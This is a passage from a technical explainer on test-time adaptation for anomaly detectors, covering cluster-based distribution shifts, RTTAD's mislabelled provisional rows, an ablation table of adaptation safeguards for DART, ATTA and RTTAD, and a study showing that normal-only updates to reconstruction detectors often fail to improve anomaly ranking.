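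Huang and colleagues created shifts in 15 datasets by grouping the normal rows into clusters. They trained only on rows from the largest cluster, then tested on other rows from that cluster, all the other clusters and the anomalies. Unlike fog, this shift affects only some of the normal data and none of the anomalies. It is also broader than a style shift, because the clusters may differ in ways that matter for other tasks.

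RTTAD averaged an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 78.3% for the same network without adaptation and 80.7% for the best competing method. But its provisional labels were often wrong. On a dataset of handwritten digits, only 7% of the rows it first selected as anomalies were anomalies, and none of those it selected in the next three rounds were. Its AUROC there still rose from 41.4% to 73.1%. On a dataset of fetal heart measurements, about a quarter of the rows it accepted as normal in some rounds were anomalies, so the selection doesn't reliably exclude novelties.

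### Do the safeguards work?

All three groups tested some of their safeguards by removing them. The table gives the average AUROC with and without each safeguard. The DART tests use corrupted images, and the ATTA tests use Road Anomaly.

| Method | Safeguard | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART, CIFAR-100 | Check for swapped prototypes | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| DART, ImageNet | Outlier filter | 86.1% | 88.0% |
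| ATTA | Keeping part of the training statistics | 86.3% | 92.1% |
| ATTA | Separate treatment of unknown pixels | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| ATTA | Reset after each image | 87.2–89.1% | 92.1% |
| RTTAD | Comparison with nearest normal rows | 64.3% | 84.1% |
| RTTAD | Retaining earlier normal patterns | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The range for ATTA without a reset comes from two orders of the same images. In both orders, FPR95 was worse than without adaptation (50.8% and 67.9%, compared with 44.6%). Gao and colleagues suggest that adapting to one image can worsen detection on the next when the images are unrelated. A reset may be less useful in a continuous video, where consecutive images share weather conditions, but they didn't test this.

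Treating unknown pixels separately also matters. With this treatment, the second stage raised average precision from 55.8% for the first stage alone to 59.1%, but without it, average precision fell to 54.6%.

RTTAD depends most on its safeguards. Removing either safeguard in the table made it much worse than the unadapted network, even though it still selected only confident rows. Removing the second training task had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 68.0%. Selecting confident rows is therefore not enough by itself. But none of these tests increases the share of novelties until they dominate the stream, as they do in the worn drill example.

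Keeping every novelty out of the updates wouldn't guarantee an improvement either. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that reconstruct time series, such as sensor readings. They used the benchmark labels to restrict updates to normal samples, which a deployed system couldn't do. Detection showed a clear gain in 63 of 180 settings, but no gain in 90. The updates reduced reconstruction error, as intended, but this didn't consistently improve the ranking of anomalies.

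One possible reason is that the network may also get better at reconstructing anomalies, a familiar weakness of reconstruction methods. If the error falls from 4 to 1 for normal samples and from 6 to 1 for anomalies, the update has lowered the error as intended but removed the difference the detector relies on. A developer who has a few labelled anomalies can check for this by scoring them again after each update. Without labelled anomalies, a falling error on normal data is not evidence that the detector has improved.
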